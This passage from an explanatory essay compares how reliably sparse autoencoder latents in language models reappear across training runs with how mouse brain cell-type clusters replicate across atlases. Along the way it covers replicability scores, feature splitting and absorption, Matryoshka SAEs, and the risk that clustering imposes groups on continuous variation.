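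Two SAEs of that size trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, SAEs with about 32,000 latents shared 42%. The blog post had reported 53% for the same layer and dictionary size, so these figures can vary considerably between experiments. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and more after longer training.

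Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer with different random seeds, and about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no partner in any of the other eight. Their fitted curve for this share falls as SAEs are added but levels off above zero, which suggests that some latents would have no partner however many SAEs one trained. Some of these unpaired latents are easy to interpret. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could tell active from inactive passages 86.5% of the time. The latent assigned to it in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to something else. Someone with only that other SAE might never have learned that the network handles such citations distinctively.

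Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up the activations, and that nobody should take its latents as the complete list of features that the network uses. *Position*, whose full title calls on researchers to prioritize feature consistency, is more hopeful. It proposes a score called PW-MCC, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient. For two dictionaries $A$ and $A'$ with $n$ latents each, it is

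$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,A') = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle a_i,\,a'_{\sigma(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert a_i\rVert\,\lVert a'_{\sigma(i)}\rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and the Hungarian algorithm chooses the one-to-one matching $\sigma$. The score is the average cosine of the matched pairs, ignoring sign. Top-k SAEs on Pythia-160M reached 0.80.

This is compatible with the 30%, because PW-MCC is an average cosine and the 30% is a share of latents. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, all of them would pass the threshold of 0.7, but the average would be the same if three quarters of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a cosine of 0.2. The dictionaries in *Position* were also smaller, with 16,384 latents, and for each design the researchers kept the settings that gave the highest PW-MCC. So 0.80 is what a careful researcher can achieve on that network,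 and a typical SAE may well do worse. The average cosine also varied with activity, from 0.51 for matched latents that were hardly ever active to 0.96 for the most active ones.

PW-MCC can be low even when every dictionary contains good matches for the true features, if the dictionaries also contain extra latents. *Position* reports a test on artificial data in which SAEs with 160 latents were trained on activations built from 80 known features. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but their PW-MCC with each other was only 0.77. Each SAE had twice as many latents as it needed, and the extra ones differed from one SAE to another.

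### Good performance without the same latents

Researchers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations or performs on standard tests. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that these measures are weak evidence of replicability. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens (words or word pieces) and compared them with an SAE trained on 500 million. Even 5 million tokens gave nearly the same reconstruction quality. Yet for one design, only 2% of the latents in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion for a shared latent, compared with 29% at 50 million.

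Even at 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of the latents, long before most of these pairs lined up closely. Such a partner may not mean much, because a matching algorithm has to pair every latent with something, much as a clustering algorithm has to assign every cell to a cluster. Ghosh and colleagues give an example from another design, in which a latent for words about cancer and medical research was paired with a latent for mathematical expressions and code, with a cosine of around 0.5.

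Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to make SAEs more replicable by adding a small penalty on the size of their weights. On Pythia-70M, with three seeds, the strictly shared fraction rose from under 2% to about 35% of the latents that were still alive. But the penalty killed most of the dictionary. In one setting, 1,699 of 16,384 latents survived. Thirty-five per cent of 1,699 is about 600, while 2% of 16,384 is about 330, so the number of shared latents grew far less than the percentage suggests. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly works by choosing a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with 1,500 latents would have learned similar ones, but they didn't run that comparison.

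### The same space with different axes

When a latent has no partner, its direction may be missing from the other dictionary altogether. But the other dictionary may also cover the same part of the space with different directions. A small example shows how completely a matching can fail in the second case. Dictionary A has three latents, along the coordinate axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Dictionary B has these three:

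$$b_1=\tfrac13(2,-1,2),\qquad b_2=\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad b_3=\tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

The directions in B have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so B is A after a rotation. The cosine between a latent in A and one in B is one entry of the B latent, either 2/3 or −1/3, so the highest cosine between any pair is 0.67. The two dictionaries therefore share every latent at a threshold of 0.65 and none at 0.7. Each latent has two partners at 0.67, so two matchings are equally good and the Hungarian algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. Many of the mouse clusters also had a second-best match nearly as close as the best.

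Yet both dictionaries span the same three-dimensional space, so any combination of A's directions can also be written as a combination of B's. This is trivial in three dimensions, because any three directions that don't lie in one plane span the whole space. But it would be a real finding if two sets of three directions spanned the same subspace in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 768-dimensional activations, because two unrelated three-dimensional subspaces would hardly overlap there.

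But covering the same space doesn't make A and B equally good SAEs. The activation (3, 0, 0) has the code (3, 0, 0) in A. In B it would need the code (2, 2, −1), and the encoders described earlier cannot output negative numbers. B's best available code is (2, 2, 0), which uses two latents instead of one and leaves a squared error of 1. If most activations lie along A's axes, training should favour A. The choice becomes arbitrary only when the activations align no better with one set of axes than the other, as might happen when one property of the network varies along several dimensions. Training can also get stuck. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the loss function, which has many low points, and the seed determines which one a run reaches.

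### Ninety-six SAEs on one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for such shared spaces in real SAEs. They trained 96 top-k SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. The runs differed only in their starting weights. For each latent in one chosen SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a close match:

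$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{s=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(e_i,\,e_j^{(s)}\right)\ge 0.7\right]$$

Here $e_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $e_j^{(s)}$ is the direction of latent $j$ in SAE number $s$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This gives each latent a reappearance probability, so a latent with matches in 76 of the 95 SAEs gets 0.8. Latents at 0.95 or above count as stable, and those at 0.05 or below count as unstable. The average probability was about 0.75. Roughly half of the latents were stable and about a tenth were unstable.

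Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable latents and, separately, sets of unstable latents four times as large, because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction badly, while removing the unstable ones barely affected it. When they replaced GPT-2's original activation with the damaged reconstruction, the model's next-word predictions also worsened much more from the loss of stable latents.

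Stable and unstable latents also responded to different things. A language model described the latents, and its descriptions of unstable ones were mostly about spelling, such as words that start with "Tro". The word "substring" appeared in 39% of these descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles, such as "no longer" and similar negations. From the descriptions alone, GPT-5 correctly classified latents as stable or unstable in 88 of 100 cases.

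Gerasimov and colleagues found a pattern in the unstable latents, which is a reason not to discard them as noise. A single unstable latent hardly ever reappeared in another SAE, but the unstable latents of one SAE together spanned approximately the same space as those of another. This is the rotated dictionary on a larger scale. By a measure that gives less weight to directions the latents hardly use, the shared space has some 450 to 500 effective dimensions out of 768, compared with about 620 for an equally large set of stable latents. A random direction would have more than half of its squared length inside a space that size, so some overlap is expected by chance. The stronger evidence is that the main directions from one seed captured the unstable latents of other seeds nearly as well as that seed's own.

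Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this mechanism could produce unstable latents by building artificial activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known directions. Eighty could point anywhere, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds found the 80 almost every time. Latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, although together they covered much the same region from seed to seed. This shows that crowding many features into a few dimensions is enough to make latents unstable, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents in GPT-2 may have other causes.

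With more training, the unstable share fell at first, then settled at around 8% and stayed there even after 10 billion tokens. The SAE's design made more difference than the amount of training. In the next table, explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
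| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The older ReLU design was the most replicable but the least accurate. Paulo and Belrose also found it more stable than top-k, but *Position* reports the opposite ranking. Its ReLU dictionaries contained many latents that were almost never active, which lowered the average. Training recipes also differed, so nobody can yet say which design replicates best in general.

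Training several SAEs can yield one that is both accurate and replicable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of many runs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from the 16,384 latents that reappeared most often. After further training on about 2 million tokens, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. With the same amount of training, an SAE started from the least replicable latents did worse than one started from random weights. On standard tests, the pooled SAE was slightly better at isolating known concepts in single latents and slightly worse at targeted interventions. During the further training, some of its latents drifted towards directions that reappear less often across runs. Those directions evidently help with reconstruction, which is another reason not to dismiss them as noise.

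The pooled dictionary resembles what neuroscientists get when they keep only the clusters that return in other datasets, but it requires many training runs. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single run which latents would return in others. They found that latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones. They had expected the reverse, because every seed should be forced to find isolated directions, while crowded regions should leave more freedom. On Pythia-70M, a latent's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary predicted its stability with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.61 for how often it was active. Six such statistics combined gave an AUROC of 0.87.

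Some of these matches could be false, because in a crowded region a latent could pass the threshold by matching a neighbour of its true counterpart. Lim and colleagues therefore compared when the latents were active. A stable latent's activity had a typical correlation of 0.90 with that of its best match and a correlation of 0.03 or less with that of its second-best match. When they rotated one of the dictionaries at random, no latent had a match above 0.7. Stable latents are thus much easier to tell apart from their closest alternatives than the mouse clusters are. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, though, because Lim and colleagues tested only those that had already passed the threshold in every run, whereas the average of 0.6 for the mouse brain includes both good and bad clusters.

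### Coarser groups and shared mistakes

Broad cell types replicate better than fine ones. Even with randomly chosen genes, Crow and colleagues could tell neurons from other brain cells across eight datasets with an average AUROC of 0.80. They found evidence of replication for 24 of 45 fine subtypes of inhibitory neurons from three studies. French and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of seven datasets from mouse motor cortex, which found 70 highly replicable types and less agreement as the divisions became finer.

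French and colleagues merged clusters into coarser ones to get more matches between the two atlases, but gained only a few. If two teams have divided the same cells along different boundaries, merging two neighbouring clusters in one atlas may not produce a cluster that exists in the other. For SAEs, the coarser unit that replicates may be a subspace, which is harder to label than a broad group of cells. A neuroscientist can name and count the cells in a group, but a subspace has no preferred directions for a label to describe.

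Broad groups can also be wrong, even if their parts replicate perfectly. Atlases of the primate brain list a group of inhibitory neurons called Pax6, after a gene, but mouse atlases do not. In *The misplaced mouse Pax6 interneuron subclass*, Werner, Suresh and colleagues (2026) took mouse clusters that had replicated across eight datasets and matched them to the primate groups by overall gene expression. They found the missing cells under a different label. Nearly all the mouse clusters labeled Sncg, after another gene, matched the primate Pax6 group, and most of those that matched the primate Sncg group were labeled Vip. The mistake recurred across mouse datasets because researchers all relied on the same few marker genes to name the clusters.

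Two runs can agree because of something they share. Both whole-brain atlases used the same strain of laboratory mouse and sequencing kits from the same company, so a quirk of the strain or the kits could produce the same cluster in both. Gerasimov and colleagues, Lim and colleagues, and Paulo and Belrose each kept the data and its order the same across their SAEs. Lim and colleagues think this makes latents easier to match, but they have not tested the effect of changing the order. They also point out that two latents can be active on the same words without playing the same part in the network's computation.

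When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights as a control, the stable latents almost disappeared, so stability depends on something that GPT-2 learned. But a stable latent isn't necessarily one of the network's own units. As in the toy example with the activation (3, 4), training can merge two separate properties into one latent when they occur together in a fixed proportion. If they always did so in the training texts, SAEs with different seeds could all learn the same latent, which would have a reappearance probability of 1 despite combining two features.

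## How many units there are

The comparisons so far involved lists of similar length, such as 5,322 clusters against 5,030, or two dictionaries of the same size. When one list is longer, it may only divide the same groups more finely. The two lists conflict if its boundaries fall in new places instead.

### Splitting and regrouping

A fine classification is nested in a coarse one if each fine unit lies entirely inside a single coarse unit. When every cell has one label at each level, a simple score measures how close two classifications come to this:

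$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{f}\max_{c}\, n_{fc}$$

Here $n$ is the number of cells, and $n_{fc}$ is the number with fine label $f$ and coarse label $c$. For each fine unit, the formula counts only the cells in the coarse unit that holds most of them.

Suppose a coarse clustering puts 60 cells in group A and 40 in group B. A finer clustering that splits A in half and leaves B intact scores 1. Another finer clustering also has three groups: one with 35 cells from A, one with 25 from A and 15 from B, and one with the remaining 25 from B. It scores (35 + 25 + 25)/100 = 0.85. The mixed group regroups cells from A and B instead of subdividing either, so merging the three groups cannot recover A and B.

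A score of 0.85 is less impressive than it looks. Large groups with labels unrelated to A and B would score about 0.6, because about 60% of the cells in each would come from A. Very small groups score well whatever their boundaries, since a group of one cell always falls entirely within A or B. It also helps to run the algorithm twice at the same resolution, because if those two runs disagree about 15 cells in 100, the change of resolution may not be the cause of the mismatch.

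Increasing the number of groups can bring together cells that were previously separated, even if the algorithm always finds the best grouping. Suppose the activity of one gene in four cells is 0, 4, 6 and 10, and k-means finds the grouping with the smallest total squared distance from the cells to their group averages. The best two groups are {0, 4} and {6, 10}, with a total of 16. The best three are {0}, {4, 6} and {10}, with a total of 2, so the cells at 4 and 6 are now in the same group.

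An algorithm that builds a tree from the bottom up can't do this. It joins 4 and 6 first, then arbitrarily adds either 0 or 10 to them. The resulting groups nest, but the two groups have a total of 18.7 instead of 16, which makes them a worse division into two. So nesting is evidence about the cells only if the algorithm could have produced groups that didn't nest.

### When to stop splitting cells

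Of the two mouse atlases, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) has more clusters. The researchers measured about 7 million cells, roughly 5% of those in a mouse brain, and kept about 4 million after quality checks. Their taxonomy has four levels.

| Level | Units | How the researchers arrived at them |
|---|---|---|
| Class | 34 | Leiden at resolution 0.2 gave 48 groups, which they revised by hand |
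| Subclass | 338 | Leiden at resolution 8 gave 240 groups, which they revised by hand |
| Supertype | 1,201 | Leiden within each subclass, then revision by hand |
| Cluster | 5,322 | Repeated splitting until a rule stopped it, then corrections |

The stopping rule concerns the bottom level. The software kept splitting groups of cells as long as every pair of clusters differed in enough genes, and a gene counted only if it was nearly on in one cluster and off in the other. At least 40% or 50% of the cells in one cluster had to express the gene, depending on the sequencing kit. Its activity had to differ more than twofold between the clusters, and the share of cells expressing it had to be more than 70% lower in the other cluster. For example, if 60% of the cells in one cluster expressed a gene, fewer than 18% could express it in the other.

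Each qualifying gene added up to 20 points to a score, with more points for a statistically clearer difference, and the total had to exceed 150. Seven genes can give at most 140 points, so two clusters had to differ in at least eight. Each cluster also needed at least 4 or 10 cells, again depending on the kit. The threshold of 150 has no special biological meaning. Collecting more cells can also turn one cluster into two, because the same difference is statistically clearer between larger groups and therefore scores higher.

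The number of clusters rose when Yao and colleagues relaxed the rule for some cells. After removing noise, they had 5,200 clusters. Some clusters of astrocytes and related support cells did not capture gradual changes across the brain, and some hindbrain clusters mixed different neurons, so they clustered these cells again with a threshold of 80 points, which five genes can exceed. This raised the number of clusters to 5,291, while the total number of cells stayed at 4,041,289. The other 31 clusters came from nuclei, which they added because some neurons rarely survive the procedure that separates whole cells.

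A cluster can satisfy the rule without being a cell type. In one of the two main datasets, the researchers discarded 933 clusters as noise, mostly damaged cells or pairs of cells caught in one droplet. They also warn that some of the remaining clusters may not be true types.

The researchers built the upper levels by clustering the clusters. They used 534 genes that regulate other genes, because the result fitted existing knowledge better than one based on all 8,460 marker genes. To make the hierarchy strict, they then assigned all the clusters in a subclass to the same class and formed supertypes separately inside each subclass, so the four levels nest by design. They acknowledge that no tree captures all the relationships they found, and describe seven broad "neighbourhoods" of related cells that partly overlap and stand outside the hierarchy.

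*The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* describes a different rule, used for the other atlas. The software started with a resolution so low that all the cells formed one cluster. It raised the resolution until at least two clusters appeared and the largest was no more than 20 times the size of the next. It then repeated this inside each cluster. Splitting stopped when no resolution produced a valid division, or when the new clusters didn't have at least three marker genes in each direction to distinguish them from their siblings.

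This rule produced 4,998 clusters by the atlas's count, slightly fewer than French and colleagues used in their comparison. One rule required eight genes to distinguish any two clusters in the brain, and the other required three in each direction between sibling clusters, so the similar totals are poor evidence that the true number is about 5,000.

Any rule of this kind gets harder to satisfy as the groups get finer. *How many markers are needed to robustly determine a cell's type?* compared cell groups only with their closest relatives at three levels of a taxonomy and found that reliable markers became rare at the finest level. A strict rule will therefore fail to separate real types that differ in only a few genes, while a lenient one will also accept differences that arose by chance.

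### How many types one region supports

In an earlier study with the same first author, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried to find out how many clusters the data justify in a single region. In *A transcriptomic and epigenomic cell atlas of the mouse primary motor cortex*, they clustered seven gene-expression datasets together and obtained 116 types. They then checked how much that number depended on their methods.

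First they kept the resolution setting fixed and reduced the number of cells. The number of neuronal clusters grew with the logarithm of the number of cells, so each doubling added about as many clusters as the one before, until growth slowed at around 80,000 cells. The pattern was similar across datasets and kinds of measurement, which suggests that one atlas can list more clusters than another simply because its team collected more cells.

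Next they tested whether clusters could predict data that had played no part in forming them. They clustered the cells on some of the genes and set the others aside. From a training group of cells, they computed each cluster's average activity for the genes they had set aside, and they compared these averages with the values in the remaining cells. A simplified formula shows what to expect when $n$ training cells divide evenly into $k$ clusters:

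$$E(k) = B(k) + \sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{n}\right)$$

$B(k)$ is the error from clusters that still mix different kinds of cell, and it tends to fall as $k$ rises. $\sigma^2$ is the random variation among cells of one kind. The term $\sigma^2 k/n$ grows with $k$ because each average is taken over fewer cells. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and 1,000 cells, it is 0.01 for 10 clusters and 0.5 for 500. With 100,000 cells, it is 0.005 for 500 clusters, so even small reductions in $B(k)$ justify more splitting. The best $k$ is therefore the number of clusters worth estimating from a given amount of data, which need not be the number of cell types.

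In the real data, the error was lowest over a broad range of cluster numbers. Most datasets supported about 100 clusters or more, and the largest supported up to 600. When Yao and colleagues clustered several datasets jointly and repeated the test, the maximum fell to about 100. So much of the finest structure predicted new cells and genes in the same dataset but didn't replicate across datasets. The researchers suspect that some of it is gradual variation within types.

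A stricter test used MetaNeighbor to compare clusters derived independently from each dataset. The median AUROC was above 0.8 for divisions into fewer than 50 clusters and about 0.7 for 50 to 120. Results from three common software packages also became less replicable from about 30 clusters upwards. The researchers concluded that the data support anything from about 30 to 116 types, so a neuroscientist who needs a single list has to choose one based on its purpose.

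### How many areas the cortex has

Mapmakers disagree about the number of cortical areas partly because they count different things. Brodmann divided the cortex by changes in its cell layers. The Desikan and Destrieux atlases follow the folds of the cortex, which are visible in an ordinary scan. In 2016, Glasser and colleagues mapped 180 areas in each hemisphere by drawing borders where several kinds of measurement change together. Other maps, such as the one in *Local-Global Parcellation of the Human Cerebral Cortex from Intrinsic Functional Connectivity MRI*, come in several versions with different numbers of areas.

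| Map | Units per hemisphere | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Desikan | 35 | Landmarks on the ridges of the cortex |
| Brodmann | About 40 | Changes in the cell layers that one anatomist saw |
| Destrieux | 75 | Ridges and grooves |
| Glasser | 180 | Borders where several measurements agree |
| Local-Global | 200, 300, 400 or 500 | The user's choice |

These maps don't form a series from coarse to fine. The 35 Desikan regions would summarize the 180 Glasser areas only if each area lay inside one region, but a border in connectivity doesn't have to follow a fold.

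Researchers most often choose the number of areas for practical reasons. Arslan, Ktena and colleagues (2017), in *Human Brain Mapping*, worked with cortical surfaces of about 32,000 points. A network linking every pair of points would have about 512 million connections, most of them very noisy. Grouping the points into 180 areas would reduce that to 16,110. But with too few areas, a single area can combine parts that have clearly different connections. Arslan and colleagues cite the anterior cingulate cortex, which a standard atlas treats as one region, as an example.

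Arslan and colleagues compared 34 methods on scans of 100 people whose data had not gone into the maps the team generated itself. Most of the methods could produce any number of regions, and so could two of the controls, which used no brain activity. One control placed regions of similar size at random, and the other ran k-means on the positions of the points. Such controls matter because smaller regions tend to be more uniform wherever their borders lie, so a map with 500 regions should be compared with 500 random regions, not with a map of 50. No method did best on every test, and the team recommends choosing both the method and the resolution to suit the task.

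### What a larger dictionary adds

For SAEs, resolution is the number of latents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. A given computing budget can go toward more latents or longer training, and they found that the number of latents that minimized the loss rose steadily with the budget. They found no natural stopping point in the range they tested, just as more cells kept yielding more clusters.

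About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million active latents, so the largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many active ones. Some of the inactive latents may respond to things too rare to occur in the sample. Templeton and colleagues found that rarer concepts needed larger dictionaries to get their own latents.

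A larger dictionary can also split one of a smaller dictionary's latents into several more specific ones. Researchers at Anthropic called this feature splitting in 2023. In a typical example, a small SAE has a single latent for punctuation marks, and a larger one has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. The general latent may then disappear, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the general category may be the one the network uses. Splitting can also be an improvement. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to both senses of "bank" and splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks.

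In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs get closer to canonical units, a unique and complete set of basic units. Their first method was stitching, which inserts latents from a large SAE into a small one. If an added latent improves the small SAE's reconstruction of activations, it carries information that the small SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the small SAE probably covered that information already and now counts it twice. For example, suppose an activation has length 3 along some direction, and the small SAE already reconstructs it correctly. Adding a second latent for the same thing raises the output to 6, which gives a squared error of 9. Replacing the old latent with the new one brings the output back to 3.

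Leask and colleagues found that some latents in the large dictionaries captured information the small ones did not represent, while others re-divided what the small ones already covered. The small dictionary therefore isn't a coarse version of the whole large one, because some of the large one's latents have no parent in it.

Leask and colleagues used the second method to test whether the latents of a large SAE are basic units. They trained another SAE on the latents' directions, and it split a latent for Einstein, for instance, into components for scientists, Germany and famous people. If this decomposition is right, a finer dictionary can contain compounds as well as parts, and making it larger won't necessarily lead to the smallest units.

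However, an SAE will find some sparse approximation for almost any set of directions. The network might use the Einstein direction as a single unit that lies near the other three because the concepts often occur together. To show that the direction is a compound, we would need evidence that the network handles the parts separately.

### How a specific latent takes over from a general one

When a general latent splits into more specific ones, they either replace it or leave it intact. In absorption, the general latent remains but fails to respond to some of the cases it should cover. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words that start with S that doesn't respond to "short" because a latent for that word responds instead.

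The loss function can reward this. Suppose the network has one direction, (1, 0), for "starts with S" and another, (0, 1), for the word "short". Most S words produce the activation (1, 0), and "short" produces (1, 1), because it has both properties. Two dictionaries can rebuild both activations perfectly.

| | Clean dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the general latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
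| Direction of the "short" latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Code for other S words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for "short" | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |
| Sum of the code for "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

An encoder with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1.41) produces the codes in the right-hand column. If the text contains 1,000 S words and 50 of them are "short", the clean codes add up to 1,050 and the absorbing ones to about 1,021. Both reconstruct the input equally well, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption. Absorption similarly helps a top-k SAE, because "short" now uses one latent instead of two.

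This works only because "short" always starts with S. If the second property sometimes occurred alone, as the activation (0, 1), the absorbing dictionary would need a code of −1 for the general latent, and ReLU can't output negative numbers. So absorption is useful when one property implies another, as in a hierarchy of concepts.

The general latent now means "starts with S, except 'short'", but its name leaves out the exception. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that stops responding to "Lily". Someone who used such a latent as a detector would miss those cases. The information is still in the network, so one test for absorption uses a linear probe, a direction fitted to labelled examples of the concept. Researchers look for words on which the probe responds strongly and the latent doesn't, while another active latent points partly in the probe's direction.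 In the S-word example, the probe would lie along (1, 0) and give 1 for "short", as for any other S word.

The replicability tests described earlier could miss the problem. We can treat the two dictionaries in the table as two training runs. The general latents have the same decoder direction and an encoder cosine of 0.71, while the "short" latents have the same encoder direction and a decoder cosine of 0.71. Both pairs pass the usual threshold of 0.7 for both encoder and decoder, so both latents would count as shared, even though only one of the general latents responds to "short".

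A larger dictionary has room for more specific latents, which can absorb cases from more general ones. Increasing the resolution can therefore change what existing units mean as well as add new ones, whereas splitting a cluster of cells in two doesn't change the cluster next to it.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains absorption as splitting with a leftover category. The words that start with S are split into "short" and "S words other than 'short'", which never occur together. In a sample with 1,000 S words, 50 of them "short", a small SAE with no latent for "short" may have a general latent that responds to all 1,000. In a larger SAE, one latent responds to the 50 and another to the remaining 950. The old latent covers both groups, so the split is clean by the nesting test. But within the larger SAE, the "short" latent is not nested inside the "starts with S"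 latent, because the two are never active together.

Training may not find the dictionary with the lower calculated loss. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs fitted to artificial activations made from known features, some of them nested. None recovered the full set of features, and none merged the nested ones as the theory predicts. The SAEs rebuilt the activations almost perfectly with latents that mostly matched no single feature. Real dictionaries may therefore contain less orderly failures than absorption, and a test built around general and specific latents would miss them.

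### Learning several sizes at once

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are an attempt to keep general latents intact while adding specific ones. Bussmann and colleagues published the method in 2025. Training puts the latents in order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. With the sparsity penalty used above, the loss is

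$$L = \sum_{m\in M}\lVert h-\hat h_{1:m}\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

where $M$ is the list of group sizes and $\hat h_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

Suppose the same example has group sizes 1 and 2, with the general latent first. In the clean dictionary, this latent alone reconstructs "short" as (1, 0) instead of (1, 1), for a squared error of 1. In the absorbing dictionary, it does not fire on "short", so the reconstruction is (0, 0) and the error is 2. Absorption now adds 1 to the loss for every "short" and removes only 0.59λ. With λ = 0.1, it removes about 0.06, so absorption increases the loss overall.

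The protection depends on the group sizes. If both latents belong to the same group, every reconstruction that uses the general one can also use the specific one, and the original incentive returns. Researchers still have to choose the sizes, much as Yao and colleagues chose resolution settings for classes and subclasses. Bussmann and colleagues found less absorption than in ordinary SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction.

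The nesting in a Matryoshka SAE is also limited. The first 1,000 latents are by design part of the first 4,000, but a late latent need not be a special case of an early one. Designs such as the one in *Tree SAE* aim to learn those relations as well. They will need the same check as a tree of cell types, because a method built to produce parents and children will produce them whether or not the network has any.

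### What a hierarchy can settle

For broad groups of cells, the number of units is largely not a problem, because a tree holds every level and users can pick the one they need. When Yao and colleagues held back a fifth of the cells at a time and assigned them to the nearest group, the median accuracy was 0.98 for subclasses and 0.87 for clusters. Someone who needs only the subclass can usually ignore disputes about the clusters inside it. But a tree doesn't show how far down the divisions remain real, and the motor cortex data left that open between 30 and 116 units.

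The reply fails when cluster boundaries cross. They probably do between the two mouse atlases, since merging clusters produced few extra matches. Every higher level of a tree built on either atlas would still follow that atlas's boundaries.

SAE latents may not form a tree even in principle. A cluster of cells belongs to one subclass, but if Leask and colleagues are right, the Einstein latent belongs under scientists, Germany and famous people at once. Cutting such a structure at one level doesn't give a list in which everything appears exactly once. A passage about Einstein can activate either the three general latents or the Einstein latent, depending partly on how many latents the researcher asked for.

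## Cutting continuous variation into discrete units

Asking how many units there are assumes that cells or activations fall into separate units. If they vary gradually instead, researchers can divide them into 5 groups or 50, and no number is correct. Clustering doesn't reveal this problem, because it returns the best division it finds even when there is no good reason to divide the data.

### Good scores without any groups

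Suppose that cells differ in only one respect and lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The line has no groups, but k-means will cut it into as many equal pieces as the user asks for. Points spread evenly over a length $w$ have a variance of $w^2/12$, so the whole line has a variance of 1/12 and each of $k$ pieces has a variance of $1/(12k^2)$. The groups therefore explain this share of the variance:

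$$1-\frac{1/(12k^2)}{1/12}=1-\frac{1}{k^2}$$

When cells are spread evenly along a line, cutting the line into two equal segments explains 75% of the variance, five explain 96% and ten explain 99%. Real groups may score no higher. For example, if two bell-shaped groups of equal size have centres three standard deviations apart, cells are visibly scarcer in the middle, but splitting them at the midpoint also explains about 75% of the variance.

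Another common score, the silhouette, compares each cell's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. The maximum is 1, and the two halves of the even line score 0.63. *New approach to determine the healthy immune variations by combining clustering methods* notes that a silhouette can never confirm that data lack structure. The researchers therefore also used the gap statistic, which compares the tightness of the groups with the tightness expected in data without groups. It favoured a single group for their data on immune cells in healthy people's blood.

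Graph-based clustering can go wrong in the same way. Picture 100 cells in a ring, each linked only to its two neighbours, so that every cell has identical surroundings. If an algorithm cuts the ring into $k$ equal arcs, with $k$ at least 2, then $k$ of the 100 links run between clusters. With $\gamma = 1$, the modularity is

$$Q = 1-\frac{k}{100}-\frac{1}{k}$$

Leaving the ring whole scores 0, while dividing it into ten arcs of ten cells scores 0.8, the highest possible. With 400 cells, the best number of arcs is 20, so collecting more cells yields more clusters even though the ring still has no groups.

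Replication doesn't show that clusters are discrete types either, because gradual variation can produce both clusters that replicate and clusters that don't. On the line, two laboratories would both cut near 0.5, because the ends determine where equal halves fall, and their clusters would match well. The ring has no ends, so its ten arcs can begin at any of ten positions with the same score, and the seed determines which cells are grouped together.

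### How to look for a gap

Separate groups of cells have a gap between them where cells are rare. *A method to detect discontinuities in census data*, a paper on animal body sizes, criticizes clustering methods for dividing up variance without testing a null model, meaning one built without the structure being sought. It instead compares the observed sizes with random draws from a single bell curve to see how often similar gaps arise by chance.

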